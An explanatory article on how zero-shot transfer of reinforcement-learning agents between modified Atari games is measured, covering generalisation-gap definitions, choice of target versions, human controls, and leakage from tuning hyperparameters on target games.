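# Measuring and reporting how reinforcement-learning agents transfer between related games

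## What a zero-shot transfer test between games measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers often study agents in video games, especially the Atari 2600 games of the Arcade Learning Environment, and have usually trained and tested an agent on the same game. In a zero-shot transfer test, they instead train the agent on a source game, have it play a related target game without further training, and report how far its score falls.

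In Pong, for example, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, one moved by the agent and the other by a fixed program. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first side to reach 21 points wins, so final scores run from −21 to 21. The opponent normally follows the ball up and down. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a set of modified Atari games, includes a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained on the normal game on this version, and one agent's score fell from 18 to −15. A likely reason is that the agent placed its paddle by the opponent's position instead of the ball's, a shortcut that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had found in *Interpretable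 Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

The agent in that example learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm. Its policy is the function that maps input to action. Here the input is four successive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and the output is a probability for each joystick action. An episode is one game from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards, which in Pong equals the final score. A training run is one complete course of learning, starting from random weights. Blüml and colleagues made three runs of 200 million frames each, with different random seeds. Hyperparameters are settings that the experimenter fixes and the learning algorithm does not change, such as the learning rate (2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in this case) or the number of games played in parallel (10).

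A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in a training run. A run can produce dozens of checkpoints that play differently, so "the agent" in a transfer result always means a particular checkpoint or set of checkpoints. Most of the other agents in the same study came pretrained from public repositories, so someone else had already set their hyperparameters and chosen which checkpoint to publish.

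### A family of games

To say what the fall from 18 to −15 measures, one needs a description that covers both versions of Pong at once. The usual one is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single game by its states, the available actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. The contextual version adds a variable c, the context, which says which member of a family of games is being played. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

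M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c))

Here S′ is the set of underlying game states, A the actions, O the possible observations and C the set of contexts. The reward function R, the transition rule T and the function φ, which turns a state into what the policy receives, may all depend on the context c. The distribution of starting states, p(s′|c), may also depend on c, and p(c) is the frequency of each context. Each value of c defines one ordinary game. All games in the family have the same actions, and the context cannot change during an episode.

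The experimenter then picks two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. In the Pong case, C_train contains only the normal opponent and C_test only the still one. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the context is the random seed that determines a level. Agents train on 200 seeds, and the test draws from the full set of seeds.

Kirk and colleagues define a zero-shot policy transfer problem by the choice of M, C_train and C_test. The task is to produce a policy with the highest possible expected return on the test contexts, using a fixed number of steps and episodes on the training contexts only. Writing R(π, M|C_test) for the return of policy π averaged over the test contexts, they define the generalisation gap as

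GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test)

For the PPO agent in Pong, the gap is 18 − (−15) = 33 points. A positive gap means the policy did worse on the target. The transfer loss is this gap under a stated normalisation, which is needed to average Pong with a game whose scores run into the thousands.

Both terms in the subtraction have to be the same kind of return. They are easy to mix up because most algorithms learn from a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less, while published game scores are undiscounted sums. The problem statement in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs a discounted training return with an undiscounted test return. This is fine as a description of overfitting, but the difference between the two returns would have no clear meaning.

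The same paper points out that a gap can open even when the training contexts come from the test distribution, because there are too few of them. Testing outside that distribution adds a further difficulty, which some protocols measure separately. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) samples 20 contexts for training, 20 for evaluation inside the training range and 20 for evaluation outside it, runs ten episodes in each context, and reports three averages. A test with a single source game cannot separate these two effects, because one context does not define a range. The 33-point gap in Pong therefore combines the loss from training against only one opponent with any effect specific to the new opponent.

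### Shifts in observation, dynamics and reward

A domain shift is any difference between source and target in what the policy receives, how the game responds, or how points are scored. In the notation above, these correspond to φ, T and R changing with the context.

In Freeway, a chicken crosses several lanes of traffic. One HackAtari variation is an observation shift because it paints all the cars black without changing how they move. The still opponent in Pong is a dynamics shift because the colours and shapes stay the same, but the opponent's paddle no longer responds to the ball as it did. For a reward shift, Delfosse and colleagues suggest Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo can collect points by punching monkeys on the way to her joey. Giving fewer points for punches and more for reaching the joey changes the aim of the game without changing how any object behaves.

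Some changes are harder to classify. Kirk and colleagues keep a separate class for changes to the starting state, which also change the set of states the agent can reach. Delfosse and colleagues classify a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man as a change in dynamics. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues tested a trained agent on Amidar, a game about tracing the lines of a grid. They started it with one line segment already filled in, a position it could never have met in training. The agent was at least as close to finishing the level as usual, yet its reward fell by an order of magnitude. Witty and colleagues called this a test of generalisation and reserved "transfer learning" for changes to the transition rule, so the still opponent in Pong would count as transfer under their definition. The contextual description covers both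 cases, but readers can then no longer tell from the word "gap" what kind of change produced it.

The same change to a game can also be a larger shift for one policy than for another, depending on the input each receives. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained world models, which are learned predictors of what an action will lead to, in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the other rooms under the same rules of movement. Prediction error rose in the new rooms when the input was the agent's global position and direction, but stayed much more stable when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles. Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favors distances, because they hardly reflect which room the agent is in. The comparison also measures only prediction error, and a policy's score may not follow it.

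When a transfer test changes the reward, a frozen policy plays exactly as before unless its input reveals the new scoring, so the test may only rescore old behaviour. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy case with two actions and two contexts, each numbered 0 and 1, where the reward is 1 if action and context differ and 0 if they match. An agent trained only in context 0 learns to choose action 1, which earns nothing in context 1. If the agent cannot observe the context, its zero score reflects missing information, since no amount of skill would have told it to switch. Pong with the still opponent is a fairer test in this respect, because the ball remains on the screen and a policy that follows it has all the information it needs.

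### What "zero-shot" rules out

In a zero-shot test, the policy's weights stay frozen and the agent gets no practice on the target game. Fine-tuning continues training on the target game, so it measures how quickly an agent recovers instead. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) distinguishes these settings by the number of practice episodes allowed in the test context. Typical work on transfer learning and on meta-learning (training an agent to learn new tasks quickly) allows several, while zero-shot generalisation allows none.

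An agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour within an episode. Under the definition by Kirk and colleagues, a policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode, so an agent with a memory could notice after a few rallies that the opponent has stopped moving and play differently from then on. It must not carry that information into the next episode.

The phrase "zero-shot reinforcement learning" also has a narrower meaning. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, use it for an agent that explores an environment without rewards and can then pursue any reward function it is given, without further learning or planning. The environment stays the same, and the paper explicitly leaves slight changes to it out of scope. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*,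 also use this sense, for problems that share states, actions and dynamics and differ only in reward. Jeen's thesis uses the term for both new tasks and new dynamics. In its example, a thermostat agent trained to hold 22 °C faces a new task if asked for 18 °C, and new dynamics if moved to another building with the target still at 22 °C.

In practice, the two senses of zero-shot transfer differ in what the agent receives at test time. In the narrower sense, it receives a description of the new reward or some samples of it. The Pong agent receives only the game's frames, so a strong result of one kind is not evidence for the other.

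### Why the target score and the loss can disagree

The objective in the transfer problem is the return on the test contexts, not the gap between training and test scores. Kirk and colleagues treat the gap as a supplement to the test score and warn against using it alone, since a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of about zero. In Pong, for example, Delfosse and colleagues measured a score of about −20 for random play against the still opponent for *HackAtari*. Random play does about as badly in the normal game, where its score can hardly fall any further because the minimum is −21.

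The effect also occurs with policies that are not random. The scores below come from Blüml and colleagues. DQN and IMPALA are two other learning algorithms, and each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game and change | Agent | Source score | Target score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling, player shifted | DQN | 34 | 36 | −2 |
| Bowling, player shifted | PPO | 67 | 63 | 4 |
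| Space Invaders, shields moved one pixel | PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | −127 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved one pixel | IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 1,099 |

Ranked by loss in score, DQN comes first in Bowling and PPO in Space Invaders. Ranked by target score, both come a distant second. In Space Invaders with the shields moved, IMPALA scores nearly seven times as much as PPO. The target scores are also firmer evidence here, because their 95% confidence intervals lie well apart in both games (in Space Invaders, 1,320 to 1,725 for PPO and 6,222 to 15,419 for IMPALA). IMPALA's loss of 1,099 points may be noise, because the interval for its target score falls entirely inside the interval for its source score.

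The loss may still be worth looking at, because someone choosing an algorithm for a setting that no benchmark resembles may prefer the one whose performance changes least. Kirk and colleagues accept this as a reason to report the gap. But a loss can shrink because the target score is better or because the source score is worse, and stopping training early may well lower the source score. Readers cannot tell which happened unless both scores are published with the loss.

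An experimenter who wants a figure like the 33 points in Pong must make several decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The experimenter first chooses the games, which determines what shift the test contains and whether the target is harder in itself. The hyperparameters are next, and they must be fixed before anyone has seen a target score. The experimenter then needs a rule for choosing which training checkpoint to test, enough episodes and independent training runs to tell a loss from noise, and a formula that turns two scores into a loss. If the policies receive different inputs, such as pixels for one and a list of objects for another, the experimenter must also decide what would make their losses comparable.

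## Choosing the games to test on

An agent may score lower on the target game than on the source game because its policy depends on something that changed, because the target is harder for any player, or because the target offers fewer points. Experimenters cannot separate these causes from the two scores alone, so they have to pick target games that rule some of them out. Researchers working with Atari have done this in three ways. Some use the alternative versions that came with the original games, some sort complete sets of those versions by what changes, and some edit the games to make them easier.

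### Versions built into the cartridges

Many Atari 2600 cartridges contain several versions of one game, which players select with switches for game mode and difficulty. The Arcade Learning Environment emulates those switches and offers 414 versions of 48 games. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) proposed these versions as a test of generalisation and reported the first scores on them. Game designers made the versions decades ago to entertain people, so no researcher could have designed them to make a learning agent look good or bad.

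The study used 13 versions of four games. In Freeway, one mode has more and faster traffic, including buses, and another varies the speed of the vehicles. The higher difficulty sends the chicken back to the start after a collision instead of back one lane. In HERO, the player searches a cave system for a trapped miner, and the later modes start at higher levels. The Breakout mode hides the bricks, which flash briefly when the ball hits them. In Space Invaders, the shields may slide from side to side, the aliens may stay invisible until the player hits one, and the higher difficulty widens the player's ship, which makes it easier for bombs to hit.

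Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default version of each game for 50 million frames, in five runs, and then had the frozen policies play 100 episodes on each of the game's other versions. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on each target, also for 50 million frames. Such an agent's score is a target-trained reference, a measure of how well the same algorithm can learn the target with a stated amount of training. The last column below gives the score for repeating the best action throughout the game.

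| Target version | Default-trained agent, default game | Default-trained agent, target | Target-trained agent, target | Best single action, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, dense fast traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, dense fast traffic, higher difficulty | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway, varying speeds | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| HERO, mode 1 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
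| HERO, mode 2 | 9,034 | 34 | 326 | 12 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 | 193 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields, wider ship | 699 | 140 | 699 | 181 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 (invisible aliens) | 699 | 179 | 518 | 175 |

The version of Space Invaders with moving shields gives the cleanest result. Agents trained on it scored 754, slightly more than default-trained agents scored on the default game, so it is no harder for DQN. Difficulty therefore cannot explain why default-trained agents scored only 259 on it.

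HERO has by far the largest loss in points, but the loss is much harder to interpret. Agents trained on the default game usually reached level 3 and sometimes level 4, while mode 1 begins at level 5. Farebrother and colleagues note that level 5 adds very few new mechanics, and suspect that the agents had memorised routes. But agents trained on mode 1 itself scored only 1,425 points, with a standard deviation of 1,755 across runs. At least 7,600 of the 8,952 points lost between the default game and mode 1 therefore match the difference between what DQN can learn in the two versions.

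In Freeway with dense traffic and the higher difficulty, the target-trained agents scored zero, while an agent that repeated one action scored 4.2. Farebrother and colleagues describe the target-trained score as, in theory, an upper bound on what DQN can do in a version, but a score of zero gives no idea of what a good policy would score.

The last column also changes how the Space Invaders and HERO results should be read. With invisible aliens, the default-trained agents scored 179, while repeating the best single action scored 175. In mode 1 of HERO, the scores were 82 and 76. Training for 50 million frames on the default game therefore gave almost no advantage over repeating one action. Because the agents' scores were already close to that of the simplest possible policy, one could not tell from them whether an even larger change to the game would have harmed performance more.

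An experimenter who uses versions made by a game's original designers needs a correct account of what each version changes. Farebrother and colleagues describe mode 4 of Freeway in one place as the dense-traffic mode with varying speeds, and in another as the default game with varying speeds. The second is more likely, because DQN learned mode 4 almost as well as the default game and hardly learned the dense-traffic mode at all. They also describe mode 9 of Space Invaders only by its invisible aliens. Later work on the full set of versions indicates that mode 8 changes only the aliens' visibility, and that mode 9 also has moving shields. A reader who took the fall to 179 as the effect of invisibility alone would be overlooking the moving shields.

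### Complete sets of versions

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, used every version of three games, 72 versions in total. With this approach, researchers have to choose the games but not the versions. Rusu and colleagues chose the three bestselling titles from the four that Farebrother and colleagues had used.

Each version of a game is a combination of factors, which are features that the designers could switch or set. Space Invaders has five factors: a wider cannon for the player, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs and invisible aliens. Each is either present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 versions. Breakout has two paddle widths, three sets of rules (the standard game, a race against the clock, and a game in which the ball passes straight through the bricks) and four options for controlling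 the ball or hiding the wall, which gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 versions. Freeway has two collision penalties, four traffic densities and two kinds of vehicle speed (constant or randomised), which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 versions.

Rusu and colleagues trained agents on every version for 200 million steps with Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN, and tuned the hyperparameters separately for each version. They then tested the agents from the default game on all the other versions. The scores below are for the versions of Space Invaders with exactly one change.

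| Change from the default game | Default-trained agents | Target-trained agents | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,168 | 2,168 | 100% |
| Zigzagging bombs | 1,243 | 2,250 | 55% |
| Invisible aliens | 278 | 838 | 33% |
| Moving shields | 427 | 1,656 | 26% |
| Faster bombs | 260 | 1,783 | 15% |
| Wider cannon | 106 | 1,939 | 5% |

Default-trained agents score about the same with invisible aliens (278) as with faster bombs (260), but the target-trained scores show that the two results have different causes. Rainbow-IQN can learn to cope with faster bombs but learns much less when it cannot see the aliens, so difficulty accounts for more of the fall in the invisible-aliens version. The wider cannon barely affects what an agent can learn, but default-trained agents can do almost nothing with it. Widening the cannon changes both how it looks and which bombs hit it, so this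 version does not fit neatly into one type of domain shift.

The quality of a target-trained reference depends on the algorithm used to train it. In Freeway with dense traffic, DQN learned to score 4.8, while Rainbow-IQN, which trained for longer, scored 25.8. In the race-against-the-clock version of Breakout, the default-trained agents scored 117 and the target-trained agents 72, although the ball and paddle behave as in the default game and only the display differs, showing the time instead of the score. Rusu and colleagues did not expect this result. The target-trained agents most likely learned poorly, since the default-trained agents' score shows that a higher one was possible.

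The loss on a given target also varies with the source agent. In Breakout with hidden bricks, DQN's score fell from 72.5 to 43.4 (first table), while Rainbow-IQN's fell from 265 to 22. Rainbow-IQN therefore scored higher than DQN on the default game but lower on the changed one. The two studies used different algorithms, network sizes and training lengths, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference.

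#### Separating single factors from interactions

With a complete set of combinations, an experimenter can measure how much each factor matters on average and test whether the factors act independently. Rusu and colleagues did this with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the differences between scores into parts due to individual factors, combinations of factors and chance. They used three agents per version and estimated the chance variation from the differences between those three.

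The main effect of a factor is the difference between the average score over all versions with the change and the average over all versions without it. Across the 32 versions of Space Invaders, agents trained on the default game averaged 67 points with the wider cannon and 389 with the normal one. The F statistic in ANOVA is the ratio of the variance that the factor accounts for to the variance among agents on the same version. For the wider cannon, F was 319, far more than chance would produce.

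Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The default-trained agents scored 2,168 with neither change, 427 with moving shields, 106 with the wider cannon, and 132 with both. If the effects added up, the two changes together would lower the score by 1,741 + 2,062 points, to −1,635. The actual score is 1,767 points higher, and that difference is the interaction.

Rusu and colleagues found statistically significant interactions between factors in the zero-shot scores for all three games. Each factor also had a significant effect on its own, except the zigzagging bombs, which missed the threshold after correction for multiple comparisons. The factors with the largest F were the wider cannon in Space Invaders, the rules in Breakout and traffic density in Freeway.

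Rusu and colleagues conclude that interactions between modifications hinder transfer, over and above the modifications themselves. Their Space Invaders scores do not support this conclusion well. No score in that game can fall below zero, so two changes that each remove most of the points are bound to interact in an analysis of raw scores. Multiplying the effects instead of adding them allows for this. Moving shields leave 20% of the default score and the wider cannon leaves 5%, so together they should leave about 1%, or 21 points, but the agents scored 132. For all ten pairs of changes in Space Invaders, the agents scored higher on the combined version than multiplication predicts, probably partly because even aimless play scores some points. The single changes are therefore enough to explain the very low scores on Space Invaders versions with several changes.

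In Freeway, agents trained on the default version scored 33.1 both with and without a harsher penalty for collisions, but only 0.4 with denser traffic. The unchanged score is weak evidence that the agents can adapt, because a policy that rarely hits a car will rarely incur the penalty.

#### The default game as a source

Most transfer studies train on the default game because it is the standard one. Rusu and colleagues tested that choice by having agents trained on each version of a game play every other version. They divided each score by the score of the agents trained on the target version, and arranged the results in a transfer matrix with a column for each source version and a row for each target.

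The default game was often not the best source, particularly for targets that combine several changes. Playing each episode with a policy picked at random from the three best source policies for that target gave a median above 40% of the target-trained score and beat the default-trained agents in all three games. A source version picked at random did not have the same advantage, and in Breakout it was worse than the default.

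Nobody could use the better strategy in a true zero-shot test, because finding the three best source games requires playing the target. The matrix still helps interpret a loss, because it shows that default-trained agents can score low due to an unhelpful source game, even if the same algorithm would have transferred well from another version. A claim that an algorithm generalises poorly therefore needs evidence from more than one source game.

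### Simplified versions with a human control

Blüml and colleagues designed the changes themselves to control the difficulty, which meant giving up the protection against experimenter bias. They argue that if a target game is easier than the source, a fall in score must come from the way the policy works rather than from difficulty.

The source code of the Atari games is proprietary, so HackAtari alters the games through the console's memory. While the emulator runs, it overwrites the memory cells that hold a colour, an object's position or the level number. This adds almost nothing to the running time. The collection has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of them remove or freeze some part of the game, so most should be easier than the originals.

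In Pong, one memory cell controls the ball's horizontal speed, and a positive value means the ball is moving towards the agent. The program keeps the opponent still whenever the value is positive by writing the opponent's previous vertical position back into memory.

A policy that follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball does well in the normal game, because the two are usually level. In the edited game, the opponent's paddle stays at the height from which it last hit the ball, while the ball may rise or fall on its way across, so the policy moves its own paddle to the wrong place. This is an example of shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that predicts the right action in training only because it happens to accompany what matters.

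Inspecting the network would not have shown which policy the agent had learned. Researchers often use importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. For PPO agents in Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent was watching the ball.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that play from pixels. Five went from winning the normal game to losing by 13 to 18 points against the still opponent. The sixth, IMPALA, went from winning by 9 points to winning by 6, with overlapping confidence intervals. So training on normal Pong does not always produce the shortcut. But IMPALA had both a different algorithm and a larger network, and the study did not vary the two separately.

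#### The human study

Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 of the edited games to check that they are easier than the originals. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and gave each person one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the edited version for 15 minutes. Each participant was paid £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 that depended on their scores in the last two phases.

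The study excluded 32 of the 160 people who completed it because they had stopped playing, missed a phase or had technical trouble. That left 128, or between eight and nine people per game. The main text gives the number as 134 in one place, but its description of the set-up and the appendix both give 128.

Blüml and colleagues report that people improved greatly on 11 of the 15 changed games and noticeably on two, but declined slightly on Bank Heist and noticeably on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others did worse. The table shows scores for eight of the games, first on the original and then on the changed version.

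| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Pong, still opponent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
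| Asterix, Obelix as the player's character | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars in place of banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People always played the changed version last, after at least 25 minutes on the original, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the changed version, while the agents' weights were frozen. Briefing pages helped them too. The sample page for Freeway explains the aim, scoring and controls, and states that all cars are stopped.

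This matters little for testing whether the changed game is easy for people, but it matters a great deal for the further claim that people adapt far better than the agents, because the people were not taking a zero-shot test. The size of the human improvement also varies. In Pong, the average rose from −15 to −12, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6). People also scored about as low in the changed game as most of the agents did. For Pong, the study supports only the conclusion that the still opponent makes the game no harder for people.

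#### What a fall on an easier game shows

Pong is the best evidence for the shortcut argument because the ball is still on the screen, the aim and the scoring are the same, and there is a specific explanation of how the policy goes wrong. Few of the other games meet all three conditions.

In Kangaroo, the edit removes the monkeys, and with them both the danger and the points for punching them. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents in this game prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey. A policy that had learned to stay in one place and punch would score zero in the edited game, however well it played the original. People still score plenty of points in the edited game, but by playing differently. In Seaquest, where a submarine earns points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers, removing the enemies has the same effect.

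The agents in Kangaroo may well have missed what the designers intended, but unlike the agents in Pong, they had not mistaken an accidental cue for the real one. Punching monkeys did earn points in the source game, and nothing in training indicated that the joey was supposed to matter more. People could read the aim on the briefing page, and they already know what a mother looking for her young is likely to want. If an agent's performance falls because it lacks this knowledge, the fall shows that the source game did not teach it.

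Asterix has the opposite problem, because replacing the player's character with Obelix makes points easier to score even without skill. The change raised the score of random play from 219 to 2,063, so easier scoring may explain part of the 15-fold improvement by people and the 68-fold improvement by IMPALA.

In Freeway, a small detail of the edit can change which algorithm scores higher. HackAtari has two versions in which all the cars are stopped, and judging by its name, the second stops them at the edge of the screen. People played only the first version. PPO, which scores 31 in the normal game, scored 8 in the first version and 39 in the second, while IMPALA scored 35 in the first and 11 in the second. Testing on either version alone would suggest that only one of these algorithms copes with stopped cars, and which one would depend on the version chosen.

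For the human study, Blüml and colleagues picked a variation of each of the 15 games on which most agents had lost performance and people could be expected to hold steady or improve. This is a reasonable way to test whether known failures are due to difficulty. But the number of games on which agents did worse and people did not is partly a result of this selection, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail on easier games. They did not include the second stopped-car version of Freeway, for example, on which three of the six agents improved.

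Blüml and colleagues define a simplification as a change after which human performance does not fall. The changed maze in Ms. Pac-Man is one of the exceptions, with human performance falling by about a third. They suggest that fatigue may have contributed, since most participants had already declined a little between practice and the first scored phase. They also suggest that people may have learned safe routes that were no use in the new maze, which is the kind of failure the study attributes to the agents. PPO's score fell far more, to 357 points, not far above the 202 of random play. But because people also found the new maze harder, the size of PPO's fall does not show whether it had relied on a shortcut or the maze was simply more difficult.

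A human control shows whether a version of a game is easy for someone with a human's knowledge, while a target-trained reference shows whether the algorithm could have learned that version. The human study includes only the human control. In Freeway with stopped cars, for instance, people scored 36, while PPO's score fell to 8. Training PPO on the edited game would show whether it can also reach 36. If it could, the fall to 8 would clearly be due to the policy PPO had learned in normal traffic.

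### Dividing versions into source, validation and target sets

An experimenter usually needs changed versions of a game both for the final test and for making decisions during development, such as which learning rate to use or which checkpoint to keep. A version used for those decisions is a validation variant. Its score cannot also be the reported result, because the experimenter has already picked the agent that does well on it. The experimenter has to decide which versions to use for each purpose before any of the agents under test plays a target.

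Named factors make this fairly easy. In Space Invaders, one could reserve a whole factor for the final test and let validation cover the other four. Faster bombs would be a good choice, because the scores of the target-trained agents show that an agent can learn to deal with them. The 32 versions could then be divided like this:

| Set | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The default game | 1 |
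| Validation | One or two changes, without faster bombs | 10 |
| Target: new combinations | Three or four changes, without faster bombs | 5 |
| Target: new factor | Every version with faster bombs | 16 |

An agent selected on the validation variants has an indirect advantage on moving shields or a wider cannon, even though it never trained on them. The target set of five new combinations tests whether that advantage carries over when more changes occur together. The other target set, the 16 versions with faster bombs, tests a change that played no part in any decision. The version in which faster bombs are the only change deserves a separate line in the results, because only the bombs could explain a fall in performance there.

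Many games have too few versions for such a division. Farebrother and colleagues had only one changed version of Breakout, and Blüml and colleagues tested between one and four variations per game. An experimenter can instead use some games for validation and others for the final test. This works for decisions that apply to every game, such as a learning rate, but not for choosing a checkpoint, because each game has its own training run and the best checkpoint for Freeway doesn't help in choosing one for Breakout. An experimenter with a single changed version can keep it as the target and choose the checkpoint by its score on the source game.

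Procgen generates its levels from seeds, so experimenters can create as many as they need and use separate sets of seeds for training, validation and testing. However, all three sets come from the same distribution, so the test does not measure transfer to new kinds of change.

A family of tasks that follows an explicit rule gives more control over how far the target lies from the source. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses such families for simulated control problems. In one, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and both its starting point and the goal move one unit to the left with each task. The early tasks in such a sequence could serve as sources, the next few as validation tasks and the later ones as targets, and one could plot the loss against the distance. HackAtari has no comparable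 scale, which Blüml and colleagues list among its limitations.

Subramanian and colleagues also separate training tasks from test tasks when building their measure. They train a neural network on successful demonstrations to output a value that should fall at every step towards the goal, then count how often an agent's path on a new task breaks this and related conditions. Agents with fewer violations tended to solve more of the test tasks. A task can be used as a test only if none of its demonstrations were used to train the network. The same caution applies in Atari to anything fitted to data, such as a program that picks out the objects on the screen for an agent.

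Target sets become less useful for testing transfer after they are published. Blüml and colleagues warn that as HackAtari becomes popular, agents may come to fit its particular changes. Anyone who has read that agents trained on the default game do badly with a wider cannon can design an agent to handle it, without ever running that agent on the target. The written plan for a study should therefore list the versions in each set and mark those that already have published scores. If the experimenter later drops a version, the report should include its scores and the reason for dropping it, so that readers can see whether the reported loss depends on the omission.

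## Fixing hyperparameters before the target game is played

A test is not zero-shot if the experimenter used target scores to decide how to train the policy, even if the policy's weights were frozen before the test. Suppose someone trains PPO on normal Pong with ten different learning rates, plays all ten agents against the still opponent, and publishes the agent that loses by the least. None of the agents has practised against the still opponent, but the experimenter has used ten results against it to choose which agent to publish. A person meeting the changed game for the first time could not do that. To check a study for this leak, one can ask whether somebody without a copy of the target game could have carried out every step before the final test.

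### Which settings to fix

An experimenter could adjust other settings besides the learning rate to suit a target game. The table lists some of them, with their values in the DQN study by Farebrother and colleagues and the Rainbow-IQN study by Rusu and colleagues. Regularisation means any measure during training that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely.

| Setting | DQN study | Rainbow-IQN study |
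|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00025 | Searched, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Batch size | 32 | Searched, 32 or 64 |
| Regularisation strength | Searched | None listed |
| Channels in the three convolutional layers | 32, 64, 64 | 16, 32, 32 |
| Frames per action | 5 | 4 |
| Training length | 50 million frames | 200 million steps |
| Random actions during the test | 1% | 1% |

The number of frames per action limits how quickly an agent can react, so an experimenter who knew that the target had faster bombs might lower it. A policy that gets stuck in a changed maze might score higher if 5% of its actions were random instead of 1%. Farebrother and colleagues found that as agents trained longer on the default version of Freeway, their scores in dense traffic first rose and then fell. Stopping training at the peak, or picking a checkpoint based on its target score, would use information from the target.

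The range of values in a hyperparameter search can also leak information about the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that this can happen even when researchers follow a standard selection protocol, because they may have chosen the range knowing what works on that data. It recommends testing each trained model on several targets. Settings copied from an earlier paper carry a similar risk if they were chosen using the same targets.

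### Three rules for choosing settings

Much of the evidence on how selection affects results comes from image classification. In domain generalisation, a network trains on images from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then classifies images from a new domain, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared 14 algorithms on seven datasets. For each algorithm and test domain, they trained networks with 20 random hyperparameter settings and then applied three selection rules.

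The first rule uses source data only. The experimenter holds back a fifth of the images from each training domain and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on those images. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains. In games, the equivalent rule is to pick the setting with the highest score on the source game.

Under the second rule, the experimenter scores each setting on a domain that the network did not train on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out each training domain in turn, averaged each setting's accuracy on the left-out domains, and retrained on all the training domains with the best setting. An experimenter with a single source game cannot leave one out, but can use validation variants instead.

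The third rule picks the setting that does best on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They included it for comparison and allowed only one test-domain evaluation per setting, at the end of training.

The choice of rule made a large difference on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour helps predict the label, but in a way that varies between domains. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the algorithms. ERM is ordinary training on the pooled images. IRM looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain, VREx penalises differences in error between training domains, and ARM adapts to batches of unlabelled test images.

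| Selection by accuracy on | ERM | IRM | VREx | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| Left-out training domains | 36.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Test domain | 57.8 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 63.2 |

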